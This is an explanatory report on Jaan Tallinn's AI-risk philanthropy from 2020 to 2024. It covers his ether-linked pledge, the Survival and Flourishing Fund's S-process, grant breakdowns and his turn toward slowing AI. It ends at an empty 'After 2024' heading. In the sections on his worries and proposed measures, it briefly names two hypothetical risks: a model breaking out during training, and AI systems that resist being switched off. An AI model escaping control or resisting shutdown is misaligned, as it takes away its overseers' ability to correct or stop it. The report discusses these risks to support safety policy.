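# Jaan Tallinn's philanthropic priorities and how they shifted, 2020–2024

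## Who Jaan Tallinn is and how his giving works

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, a founding engineer of the internet-calling service Skype, and one of the largest individual funders of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. His main concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Between 2020 and 2024 he gave about $144 million under a public five-year pledge. In those years his stated priorities moved from supporting research and institutions to slowing AI development.

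Tallinn studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu and began his career making computer games with two schoolmates. Their company was close to bankruptcy by 1999, and the founders took programming jobs at the Swedish telecoms firm Tele2. Tallinn then worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa for two former Tele2 employees, Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, and around 2003 its peer-to-peer technology became the basis of Skype. He sold his shares when eBay bought Skype in 2005. Around 2009 he came across the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who had argued for years that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity. Tallinn later recalled being struck by the thought that the human brain would soon stop being the main force shaping the future. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer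 Martin Rees, contributing around $200,000. Two years later he founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. He also invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Anthropic stake has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

### The five-year pledge

In 2020, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a web page setting out Tallinn's giving policies and a commitment for 2020–2024. He pledged to fund grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In 2023, for example, ether's lowest price was $1,190.03, so his commitment was $23.8 million. He gave $44 million that year.

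| Year | Lowest ETH price | Commitment | Given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | roughly $100 (implied) | roughly $2M (implied) | $4.3M, about twice the minimum |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M |

Because the formula follows the price of ether, the dollar value of Tallinn's commitment grew about twentyfold in four years without any new promise from him. It could as easily have shrunk. If ether had dropped back to $100 for a single day in 2024, that year's commitment would have been $2 million. The formula uses the year's lowest price, so the commitment starts on 1 January at 20,000 times that day's price and can only fall from there. Nobody knows the year's figure until the end of December, so no charity could safely budget on it. The arrangement is fairly comfortable for a donor who holds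 ether, because selling 20,000 coins on any day of the year would have covered the commitment, taxes aside.

Because Tallinn's giving is linked to the market, the totals are also a poor measure of how worried he was. Between 2022 and 2024 the floor rose 2.1-fold and his giving 2.2-fold, so a good part of the growth may reflect the value of his assets. When asked in 2025 what limited the size of his grants, he named crypto prices and illiquidity, meaning wealth he could not readily sell. This explanation fits 2023 less well, since his giving nearly doubled that year while the floor rose by only a fifth.

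Tallinn counts endpoint grants toward the pledge. By this he means money that reaches an organisation or person doing the work, rather than an intermediary. Some gifts are hard to classify. *July 2021*, a Long-Term Future Fund payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Tallinn, and the fund's managers decide who gets its money. Tallinn reported giving $1.9 million to such re-granting bodies in 2021 and said that some of it probably did not belong in the $22 million total. Without any of it, he would still have exceeded his pledged minimum by more than $5 million.

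### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

Much of this money passes through grant rounds organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Tallinn's donations to another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, arranges for people to evaluate them and recommends grants, which the donors then make.

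SFF's main method is the S-process, short for "simulation process", which turns several evaluators' estimates of the value of extra money into grant amounts. Tallinn chooses these evaluators, called Recommenders, from a pool of candidates, looking for a variety of perspectives and leaving part of the choice to chance. A round runs roughly as follows.

1. Each Recommender reads applications and states how much further money to an applicant would be worth. That takes three settings: the value of the first dollar, the total beyond which more money is useless, and the shape of the curve between those points.
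2. The Recommenders meet several times, argue about the cases where they differ most, and revise their numbers.
3. The funder draws curves of the same kind for the Recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them direct a further dollar.
4. The software hands out the budget in small steps, typically $1,000. Each step goes to the Recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and from there to the applicant whom that Recommender values most, given what the applicant has already received.
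5. The funder looks at the result and can change it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists these final adjustments as part of that year's procedure.

In this invented example, a funder has $400,000 to give. Anna and Ben are the Recommenders, and the applicants are a laboratory and a campaign group. The numbers below are the value of each additional $100,000 on an arbitrary scale.

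| Who values what | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, on the laboratory | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Anna, on the campaign group | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, on the laboratory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, on the campaign group | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| The funder, on money Anna directs | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| The funder, on money Ben directs | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The first $100,000 goes to Anna, whom the funder rates at 10 against Ben's 7, and she gives it to the laboratory. The second block also goes to Anna (8 against 7) and on to the laboratory, which she still rates at 7.5. The funder rates a third block for Anna at only 6, so that block goes to Ben, who gives it to the campaign group. The fourth goes to Anna (6 against 5), who again picks the laboratory. The laboratory ends with $300,000 and the campaign group with $100,000. At the last step, the funder might give the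 campaign group another $50,000.

If the funder swaps his two rows, so that he trusts Ben more, and every opinion about the applicants stays the same, the result flips. The campaign group gets $300,000 and the laboratory gets $100,000. In a real round, Tallinn can therefore move a lot of money by deciding whose judgement to follow, without forming a view on any applicant. In a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million, the Recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much money as the one with the least.

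Ben's enthusiasm was also enough to fund a group that Anna thought little of. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process deliberately favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In the 2025 round, for example, which split its Recommenders into separate tracks, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Three Recommenders on the Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of that, and the six on the Main Track for $46,000. A different choice of three people for the Freedom Track could have left the institute with very little.

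### Grants outside the main rounds

Speculation Grants are a faster route. About forty "Speculators" can approve grants from Tallinn's money before a round finishes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives their combined budget as about $20 million in early 2025, up from $4 million at the start. SFF later subtracts each grant from whatever the next round recommends for the same organisation, and raises or lowers the Speculator's budget depending on how the grant is judged in that round. Tallinn gives Speculators wide discretion. Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, wrote that he had $200,000 of Tallinn's money to distribute "in any way I see fit", ideally to something related to the survival and flourishing of civilisation. Speculators sometimes give more than the next round recommends. They had already awarded $433,911 to the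 Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, when the 2025 round recommended $289,000 for it.

The Initiative Committee seeks out people and groups to fund and does not take applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page describes discussions among Tallinn, two SFF advisers and two to five anonymous voters, guided by priorities that Tallinn wrote with the mathematician Andrew Critch, who established SFF with Tallinn's support. The committee's 2024 list has 28 gifts and grants totalling $16.6 million, equivalent to about a third of what Tallinn reported giving that year.

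Tallinn also makes direct gifts, outside SFF's programmes.

### Reading priorities from grants and statements

A list of SFF grants is therefore imperfect evidence of what Tallinn himself thought most important. SFF points Recommenders to his stated priorities but leaves them free to fund other things, and they sometimes do. Its managers also set limits. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, complained in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF had been risk-averse and "opinionated" about which grants it would allow. Habryka was describing a funding system he would like to improve on, so his account is hardly neutral, but it is consistent with several people influencing each decision.

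A missing grant is even weaker evidence of Tallinn's priorities. A reader asked whether he had lost interest in extending human life, because he no longer seemed to fund the Longevity Research Institute. Tallinn answered that he still supported the cause and believed the institute had not applied to recent rounds.

Grant amounts from 2021 and 2025 also do not measure enthusiasm on the same scale. In late 2021 good applications were scarcer than money, and one Recommender found that an applicant mostly had to look better than doing nothing. By the 2025 round, money was scarcer. Tallinn called SFF's funds "ridiculously contested" in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* and explained an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely. In that round, SFF let applicants take part of a grant as a matching pledge, payable only if other donors also gave, and the algorithm boosted the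 evaluations of those who agreed.

SFF's list also leaves out some of Tallinn's giving. In a 2025 forum comment, he said that "about half" of his philanthropy was not on it. The published totals do not clearly support this. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of SFF's homepage whose yearly figures for 2020–2024 add up to $115 million, or four-fifths of Tallinn's $144 million. But other donors have also funded SFF rounds, so some of the $115 million may not be his, and the two sets of figures may assign grants to different years. (SFF's $5 million for 2020 is more than Tallinn reported in total for that year.) He may also have been counting gifts that his yearly totals omit. It is hard to say which explanation is right, but a count of SFF grants by cause could miss much of his giving, and the missing part may not resemble the rest.

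Tallinn's own statements fill some of the gap. The most deliberate is the list of funding priorities on his website, jaan.info, to which SFF refers applicants. It can lag behind his thinking. In 2025 he described it as more than a year old and "in bad need of an update", and he forwarded a reader's criticism to the people drafting the new version, which suggests that the wording is not his alone. His yearly overviews are mostly arithmetic. They are the best source for how much he gave, but they explain little about why. He gives more of his reasoning in the forum comments underneath, where he answers questions in a few lower-case lines. These replies are candid and easy to date, but he wrote them quickly, for readers who already shared his vocabulary. Interviews give him more room to explain himself, but the journalist chooses the questions and often the quotations.

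A dated comment or interview is usually better evidence than the priorities page of what Tallinn believed at a particular moment, and both are better than inferences from his grants. But only the grants show whether he funded the priorities he stated. Among them, the Initiative Committee's gifts deserve the most weight, because Tallinn takes part in its discussions himself and the committee can give without waiting for applications.

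## 2020–2022: Alignment research and existential-risk institutions

Two years before the pledge, Tallinn explained his approach to giving at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. He looked for capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, gave them seed money, and gave more if they stayed and became productive. In about ten years he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects, almost all nonprofits. He argued that a system optimising for two targets will not do best on either, so a company that wants both profit and a better world must trade one against the other.

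He had also decided to give faster, because he thought there was a significant chance that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, and he saw no point in being richest at the moment money became meaningless. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was helping him make grants at the time. *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn’s grantmaking* describes BERI's later plan to pass most of that work to other teams, with Critch overseeing the change.

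By then, Tallinn's view of the danger had become more complicated. Yudkowsky had first persuaded him with the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system becomes good at improving AI, applies that skill to itself, and soon becomes impossible to switch off. By 2018 he also took seriously the possibility that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, could produce systems at or above human level that still could not understand their own workings. People would then no longer be the smartest planners on the planet, and he expected that to make the world unstable even without a sudden runaway in a laboratory. He checked arguments for flaws as a programmer checks code for bugs, and gave an idea some probability if he found none. He said he missed having "just one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong". Uncertainty about which scenario is right is a good reason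 to fund several kinds of research, and Tallinn described his own strategy as cultivating diversity.

### What he wanted to fund in 2020 and 2021

Tallinn gave his fullest explanation of his priorities from the early pledge years in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, published on 21 April 2021. He ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third. He included unknown unknowns because the ideas of the first two risks were less than a century old, and the next century might well add another. He left out nuclear war and climate change. He recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear weapons at around 1% or less, and he did not expect climate change to threaten human survival in the next 50 years.

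One reason Tallinn gave for putting AI first was that if people got it right, they could use it against the other dangers, whereas dealing with engineered pandemics would still leave the danger from AI. This argument holds only if safe AI arrives before such a pandemic, and Tallinn himself thought that synthetic biology was, in some sense, moving faster than AI.

In the same interview, Tallinn said he gave most of his philanthropic support to people working out how to build AI safely. He described this as doing "the homework" for those developing AI capabilities. In the *Fortune* profile *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) named some of the institutions: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the two Tallinn had co-founded, at Cambridge and in Massachusetts.

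Applicants could also look up Tallinn's priorities on his website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) said that some funders had stated their priorities. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), for a round that was to distribute an estimated $8–12 million, mentioned a statement from "our largest Funder", Tallinn. By spring 2022, a reader of his site had the impression that he was a fan of altruistic software.

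Tallinn wanted to fund useful software that no company has a commercial reason to write, in addition to his other giving. He liked that a donor could see whether people used a program and, if it would not otherwise exist, judge what the money had achieved. With research grants, it is hard to tell what would have happened without the money. He agreed that some things that are hard to measure are also very important.

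Tallinn also ranked human life extension below "civilisation's life extension", his phrase for reducing existential risk, in his reply about the Longevity Research Institute under the 2020 overview posted in April 2021. He was happy to fund both, especially as they did not compete much for talent.

### Sign uncertainty

In 2022 a reader asked Tallinn whether freely available software might do harm, for example if someone used the code to train AI. He answered that this was always a consideration. He called possible side effects "a potential expected value spoiler for pretty much all longtermist interventions" (attempts to improve the distant future), because these often work through several causal steps.

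He was describing sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance. Suppose a donor considers funding a free program that lets researchers look inside AI models. There is a 60% chance that it mainly helps them catch dangerous behaviour, which is worth +10 on an arbitrary scale. If nobody uses it in the other 40% of cases, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the worst outcome is wasted money. But if companies instead use it in those cases to build more dangerous models sooner, the expected value depends on how bad that harm is. A harm of −10 gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, a harm of −15 gives zero, and a harm of −20 gives −2. In the last case, the donor should not fund the program, even though they think it will probably help.

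Long causal chains make this worse. If each of a plan's three steps has an 80% chance of working as intended and a 20% chance of reversing the effect, the final effect is in the intended direction only about 61% of the time.

The feedback that Tallinn liked about software does not show whether a project's outcome is good or bad. Ten thousand downloads would show that people wanted the program, but there could be just as many in either case. Alignment research has the same difficulty, since a technique that makes a model do what its users want also makes the model easier to sell. Tallinn did not see this difficulty as a reason to stop giving.

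### Where the 2022 grants went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran two rounds in 2022 with Tallinn as the only funder. It listed 32 grants worth $8.6 million for the first (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022) and 28 worth $9.5 million for the second (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*, 2022). The total, $18,137,000, is about four-fifths of the $23 million Tallinn reported giving that year (*Jaan Tallinn’s 2022 Philanthropy Overview*), though some payments may belong to a different year.

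SFF describes nearly all of these grants as general support, so the sorting below goes by what each organisation mainly does.

| Category | Grants | Amount | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 8 | $5,472,000 | 30% | Alignment Research Center $2,179,000; Redwood Research $1,274,000; FAR AI $524,000 |
| Governance and advocacy | 9 | $1,515,000 | 8% | AI Impacts $546,000; Simon Institute $381,000; SaferAI $214,000; Legal Priorities Project $115,000; The Future Society $84,000 |
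| Field-building and the rationality community | 8 | $2,788,000 | 15% | Lightcone Infrastructure $1,000,000; Nonlinear $599,000; Center for Applied Rationality $450,000 |
| Other catastrophic risks | 5 | $1,355,000 | 7% | 1Day Sooner $500,000; ALLFED $427,000; ALTER $400,000 |
| Other | 21 | $3,677,000 | 20% | Pronatalist.org $482,000; Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute $461,000; Center for Election Science $437,000 |
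| Unclear | 9 | $3,330,000 | 18% | Topos Institute $1,050,000 in two grants; Alpenglow $908,000; Whylome $345,000 |

These are the recommended amounts. In six cases a larger Speculation Grant replaced the recommendation, which adds about $139,000 to the total.

Several of these classifications are debatable. AI Impacts, which makes up more than a third of the governance row, studies how AI is likely to develop, which is neither technical alignment work nor policy. ALTER, an Israeli group, works on AI as well as other risks. The Topos Institute does mathematics that may or may not be relevant to alignment. The unclear row also includes the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the Median Group, PARPA, Consequence Foundries and the Scholarship Workshop. Even if all nine unclear grants had paid for alignment research, the alignment category would have received $8.8 million, just under half the total.

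Alignment research was the largest category, but most of the money went elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, both in Berkeley, received 63% of the alignment money. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, the forum where Tallinn posts his overviews, received almost twice as much as FAR AI. The "Other" row contains some evidence of his interest in software. About $1.15 million went to three groups that build forecasting or estimation tools: the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, the Social Science Prediction Platform and Manifold Markets.

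Other grants show that the Recommenders used their own judgment. Pronatalist.org, which campaigns for higher birth rates, received more than SaferAI, the Legal Priorities Project and The Future Society combined. At least one Recommender publicly disowned a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center. AddisCoder, which teaches programming to students in Ethiopia, and the foundation of a Maine science school each received a $30,000 Speculation Grant but only a $5,000 recommendation in the round itself. When Aaronson invited suggestions for spending Tallinn's money, he listed mathematics and science teaching for school pupils among his interests, so he may well have chosen these two grants.

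### Was it "technical first"?

"Technical first" roughly describes the 2022 grants. Alignment research received 3.6 times as much as governance and advocacy, or about six times as much if AI Impacts counts as alignment. The gap depends heavily on two organisations, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood. Excluding them, alignment research received $2.0 million and governance $1.5 million.

SFF's rules may also have lowered the governance figure. When Aaronson invited suggestions, he explained that SFF required recipients to be registered charities, normally in the United States or Britain, which ruled out political advocacy groups. Tallinn would have had to fund lobbying some other way, so the small sums in the table are weak evidence that he thought policy unimportant.

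The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists Tallinn as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he had served for two years. He described a battle in the group between people concerned with existing AI, such as face recognition, and people concerned with systems that nobody had built yet. He thought both sides were too dismissive and would do better to divide the work.

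Tallinn had already funded work on present-day AI himself. Kahn reported that he gave the London company Faculty 350 ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoin in March 2020, worth about $750,000 in total when he gave them, for work on bias, privacy and transparency in current systems. His reason was still partly existential risk. He said that methods for explaining an AI system's decisions are useful in medicine now and might later make it much safer to deploy something smarter than people. The work was technical, so it hardly counts against "technical first". The gifts were an exception to his preference for nonprofits. His investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty, so he stood to gain a little if the work made the company more valuable.

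In the 2021 interview, Tallinn was already concerned about the speed of AI development, as he would be later. People who trained large models had told him they saw no diminishing returns from adding computing power. He concluded that the time left to solve alignment depended on how much computing people did, and that better hardware would shorten it. He wanted society to resist commercial and military pressures and "try to buy us more time" for alignment research and for building better tools, perhaps including narrow AI.

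He had few proposals for getting governments to provide that time. When asked whether regulation was the answer to AI that manipulates people, he said "very possibly", and he thought the European Union was well ahead of the United States. But he thought institutional coordination was "way harder to build" than personal ties. He preferred to sit in the kitchens of AI companies, talk to researchers, who were often more worried than their bosses, and introduce them to their counterparts in other countries.

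## 2023–2024: Slowing AI development becomes the top priority

In March 2023 Tallinn went beyond quiet talks with AI researchers and helped launch a public demand that their companies halt, for six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. On 21 March, people on a Future of Life Institute (FLI) catch-up call thought an open letter might be useful, and the demand was made in that letter. Tallinn explained the drafting about three weeks later in *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

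### The pause letter

Many people, including some inside the frontier labs, were privately worried, and FLI wanted each of them to know that the others were too. Lab leaders had also talked about the need to coordinate and be careful but never said when, and Tallinn suggested that they start right away.

The six-month figure went in and out of the letter's drafts. The winning argument was that if companies refused an indefinite pause, anyone could say they would have accepted a short one, whereas refusing six months would leave no such excuse. Accepting it would show that a pause was possible. Tallinn gave a somewhat different reason in April 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He said a short deadline would make it obvious that no pause was feasible without governments. Hindsight may have influenced this account, since in 2023 he still thought there was a double-digit chance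 that the letter would help bring about an actual pause.

Tens of thousands of people signed within days, whereas FLI's earlier letters had drawn about a thousand signatures or fewer. No frontier lab paused.

The letter's request was narrower than much of the debate about it suggested. In about April 2024, on an earlier episode of Manifold, Hsu asked Tallinn whether he was close to calling for a moratorium. Tallinn replied that the letter covered only frontier experiments, which he called "completely reckless", and not AI as a whole. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models. In 2023 he was thinking mainly of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind.

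### Why he wanted to slow down

Tallinn objected to how companies make frontier models, a method he called "summon and tame". A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a network on huge amounts of data, with little control over what emerges, then examines the result and tries to make it behave. This works while the system is weak, but he thought a sufficiently capable one might cause a disaster before anyone had examined it, possibly during training.

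In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Tallinn estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute carried a 1–50% risk of a disaster that would end all life, and that such increases were arriving every 6 to 18 months. The geometric mean of the risk range is about 7% (the square root of 0.01 × 0.5). He thought five or six more increases were probably possible, after which "we are more likely dead than not".

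That last step does not follow. At 7% each time, the chance of surviving six increases is 0.93⁶, or about 65%. Death becomes more likely than survival only if the risk is at least about 11% each time. That is well within his range, and a 35% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop, so the error barely weakens his case. The weak part is the range itself, which was a personal estimate. For someone who put the risk at 0.01% per increase, the same calculation would give no reason to pause.

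Tallinn thought a six-month pause would give society time to get used to living with machines that could pass for human in conversation. Researchers could study existing models, including how they work internally, where much remained to be done. Companies that wanted to resume would have a reason to find safer ways of training, and he mentioned tests at every stage of a training run as one possibility. He expected the pause to leave people better placed to deal with the problem, but not to solve it.

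A year later he was less hopeful about the research. He told Hsu that companies use almost every advance in safety to make AI more capable, because someone who understands a model better can also make it cheaper or stronger. This is the sign uncertainty he had discussed in 2022, applied to the field he had funded for over a decade. It also weakens one of his reasons for a pause, since six months of research on existing models could make the next generation stronger as well as safer. A pause helps most if the research produces ways to constrain AI, and by 2024 he favoured research of that kind. One example was a British government programme, led by the researcher David Dalrymple, in which an AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its plan was safe, and a simple program would check the proof.

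Tallinn also thought that slowing down was practical for the moment. Training a frontier model took so much computing power that only a few organisations could do it, and governments could see where it happened. He compared training to uranium enrichment, which is easier to control than the spread of enriched uranium. But slowing down would get harder as chips improved. He guessed, without much confidence, that ten or more organisations would be able to train a successor to GPT-4 within two years.

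When asked about China, Tallinn said that its companies were not racing as hard as the American ones and that its government was less willing to tolerate uncontrollable systems. He was arguing about the short term, and said that beyond about two years the world would increasingly need international agreements on compute. If three American companies had paused without such an agreement while chips kept improving, the pause might mostly have given their competitors time to catch up.

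### When the change happened

Slowing AI became Tallinn's public cause with the March 2023 letter, but his giving strategy took longer to change. In the spring 2024 Manifold episode, he said he was in the middle of switching from "just supporting AI safety research" to "more direct action". By this he meant backing competent groups that worked on legislation or mathematical constraints for AI, and serving on a United Nations advisory body himself.

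Tallinn stated this priority most clearly in a reply to a reader under his 2023 philanthropy overview, which he posted on 20 May 2024. The reader had suggested recommending fiction about rational thinking to people in AI policy. Tallinn liked the idea, but wrote that "the top priority should be to (quickly!) slow down the extinction race". If that succeeded, there would be time for "more deliberate interventions". So he still valued slower work, but put it second because it would take years and he was not sure people had that long.

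The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 help explain the timing. In 2021, Tallinn had wanted more time but had few ideas for getting governments to provide it. He told Hsu that politicians who understood the problem had become much easier to find since those releases. He expected each new model to use up some of the remaining time but also to strengthen people's resolve to act.

### Six measures for restricting AI

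When Hsu asked what governments should do, Tallinn referred him to the priorities page on jaan.info and summarized its six measures. The account below follows that short spoken summary, which included no numerical thresholds. Tallinn also did not say who would enforce the measures, so the enforcers suggested here are the ones each measure seems to need.

Under data-centre certification, companies could train frontier models only in data centres with certified safeguards, ideally built into the hardware. An inspector or government agency would have to issue the certificates and act against uncertified training. The danger is that a model learns to break out during training. Tallinn pointed out that GPT-4 had helped him configure his firewall, so knowledge of how to secure computers, and presumably how to attack them, is already in the training data.

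Speed limits would restrict how fast a finished AI system runs, rather than how fast companies develop new ones. Tallinn said AI could become a million times faster than people, who would then be like plants to it. At that speed, every second a human supervisor takes would give the AI the equivalent of eleven and a half days to think. *Keep the Future Human*, a separate proposal, describes a control mechanism that could enforce such a limit by stopping a model from running above a set speed.

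Liability laws would pass responsibility for harm back to whoever can most easily fix the cause. Suppose a hospital buys a booking assistant from a small firm, which built it on a large company's model, and a fault in the model makes the assistant give patients dangerous advice. Making the hospital pay would leave the fault in place, while making the large company pay would give it a reason to correct the model for everyone. Courts would enforce these laws only after the damage, so they suit accidents better than extinction, which they would help prevent mainly by making companies more careful in general.

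Labelling requirements would stop companies from passing off AI output as human work. Tallinn thought they were the easiest of the six. They deal with deception and impersonation, and a consumer or media regulator could probably enforce them, but they would barely slow AI development.

Veto committees are the hardest to assess because Tallinn described them only as a more complicated governance idea. The name suggests a group that could block something, perhaps a training run, but he did not say who would sit on it or what would happen if a company ignored its decision.

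Global off-switches would let people shut AI systems down if things went badly wrong. Tallinn borrowed the mechanism from synthetic biology, where scientists make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. For AI it would work roughly like this:

1. Each AI chip contains a secure component that expects a regular supply of digitally signed permissions.
2. While the permissions arrive, the chip works normally.
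3. If they stop, the secure component turns off the rest of the chip.

The chip stops by default, so nobody has to get a stop command through to a machine that might resist it. But whoever issues the permissions can switch off much of the world's AI. Tallinn offered the idea as a rough sketch and was not sure whether current graphics chips contained the necessary component.

Several of these ideas had wider support. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* also recommended certification, liability for harm, limits on access to compute, and national AI agencies that could do some of the enforcing. Although Tallinn's top priority was slowing AI development, his list doesn't include a pause. Certification, veto committees and off-switches could delay or stop frontier training, but the other measures mostly change how companies build, sell or run AI.

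### The case against the measures

In 2025 a reader told Tallinn that the measures were too soft. The reader argued that they were complicated, that companies would find loopholes, and that most lacked broad public support and established means of enforcement. The reader had liked the liability proposal but thought industry lobbying had since made it harder to pass. In the reader's view, labelling would inform the public but put little pressure on companies, and veto committees would create a false sense of security, because companies had ignored, restructured or influenced supposedly independent boards and committees before. The reader suspected that certification, speed limits and off-switches would suit the labs very well, because they could go along with years of complicated procedure and undermine it later.

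The reader suggested that Tallinn fund coalitions of residents, environmental groups and artists who already had grievances. They would oppose the local construction of giant data centres and tax exemptions for them, starting with relatively reckless companies such as Meta. This would put immediate pressure on a company and rely on planning law and ordinary politics. But a company that loses one site can often build at another, and the people who stopped it may care about water or electricity prices rather than extinction. Such campaigns could delay AI and are available now, unlike a working off-switch that could stop it.

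Tallinn did not defend the measures. He forwarded the criticism to the people updating the page, which was by then over a year old. It is unclear whether they finished the new version. In its announcement for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) still referred applicants to Tallinn's priorities but did not date or summarize them.

### Did the grants follow?

SFF lists the grants it recommended to Tallinn for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023) and for 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The 2023 figures below include Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme whose largest funder was Tallinn, and exclude money from FLI, which co-funded that round.

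| Category | 2022 | 2023, second half | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $5.47M (30%) | $6.91M (40%) | $3.63M (19%) |
| Governance and advocacy | $2.42M (13%) | $3.30M (19%) | $8.15M (43%) |
| Field-building and the rationality community | $2.79M (15%) | $3.59M (21%) | $3.52M (19%) |
| Other catastrophic risks | $1.36M (7%) | $1.81M (10%) | $0.76M (4%) |
| Other | $3.68M (20%) | $0.47M (3%) | $1.72M (9%) |
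| Unclear | $2.42M (13%) | $1.16M (7%) | $1.23M (6%) |
| Total | $18.14M | $17.24M | $19.01M |

The 2022 column includes one correction to the earlier count, which classed Alpenglow as "unclear". The 2023 list identifies it as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation. Moving its $908,000 to governance raises that category's 2022 share from 8% to 13%.

Funding shifted from alignment research toward governance about a year after the letter. In late 2023, alignment research still received twice as much as governance, and its share had grown. In 2024, governance received more than twice as much as alignment, at about the time Tallinn said he was changing strategy.

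Some classifications are arguable. Groups that test models for dangerous abilities, such as Apollo Research, METR and Palisade Research, count as alignment research here. So does the Center for AI Safety, which also does advocacy, while funds that pass money on count as field-building. But the change in 2024 is too large to depend on these choices. If every unclear grant that year were counted as alignment research, the category would reach only $4.9 million. The Center for AI Safety's separate Action Fund and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience together received a third of the governance money, but governance would still lead by $1.8 million without them.

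The size of the change may exaggerate how far Tallinn's own views moved. SFF's rules excluded political advocacy groups in 2022, but by late 2023 the Action Fund was receiving Tallinn's money through SFF's sister company, without a charity as an intermediary. It became the largest recipient of 2024, with $1,621,000. Tallinn also had a personal connection to the fund, as a December 2023 biography lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety. On the other hand, FLI put all of its $1.55 million in the 2023 round into governance groups, which may have left less for Tallinn to fund. Counting FLI's money raises that round's governance share to 26%.

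Governance is also a much broader cause than slowing AI. In 2023 PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, received $20,000, and two projects for an AI moratorium received $30,000 and $88,900. Together these grants made up 0.8% of Tallinn's total for the round. The 2024 list has no grant to PauseAI or to any project with "moratorium" in its name. Most of the governance money went to policy institutes, lawyers and groups that advise governments. Some of their work, such as AI safety litigation ($404,200 in 2023) and technical standards ($184,000 in 2024), is close to the six measures.

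One grant in the 2023 round was clearly Tallinn's own decision. About half a year after the letter, he gave $1 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group led by Max Tegmark, his FLI co-founder, before the evaluators had finished. They later recommended $223,000.

### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

The 2024 round was also the first with separate Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) explains that the political left or right tends to champion certain values, which then lose out when evaluators look for consensus. Each of the two tracks had three Recommenders and a planned budget of $1–3 million, compared with six Recommenders and $3–10 million for the Main Track.

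The Freedom Track was for work on free speech, privacy and other individual liberties, and on the right of self-governing territories to try different rules for technology. The Fairness Track was for work on monopolies in advanced AI, unfair discrimination, and giving most of the world's population a greater say in how people govern and use AI. Applicants could flag their project for either track, but Recommenders in all three tracks could support any eligible applicant.

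The Main Track gave 43% of its money to governance, the same share as the round as a whole, so the other tracks did not cause the shift towards it. But they did add different recipients. The largest Fairness Track recommendations went to the AI Objectives Institute ($419,000), a Berkeley professor ($365,000) and an AI governance laboratory at Brown University ($326,000), and the Main Track funded none of them.

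### After 2024

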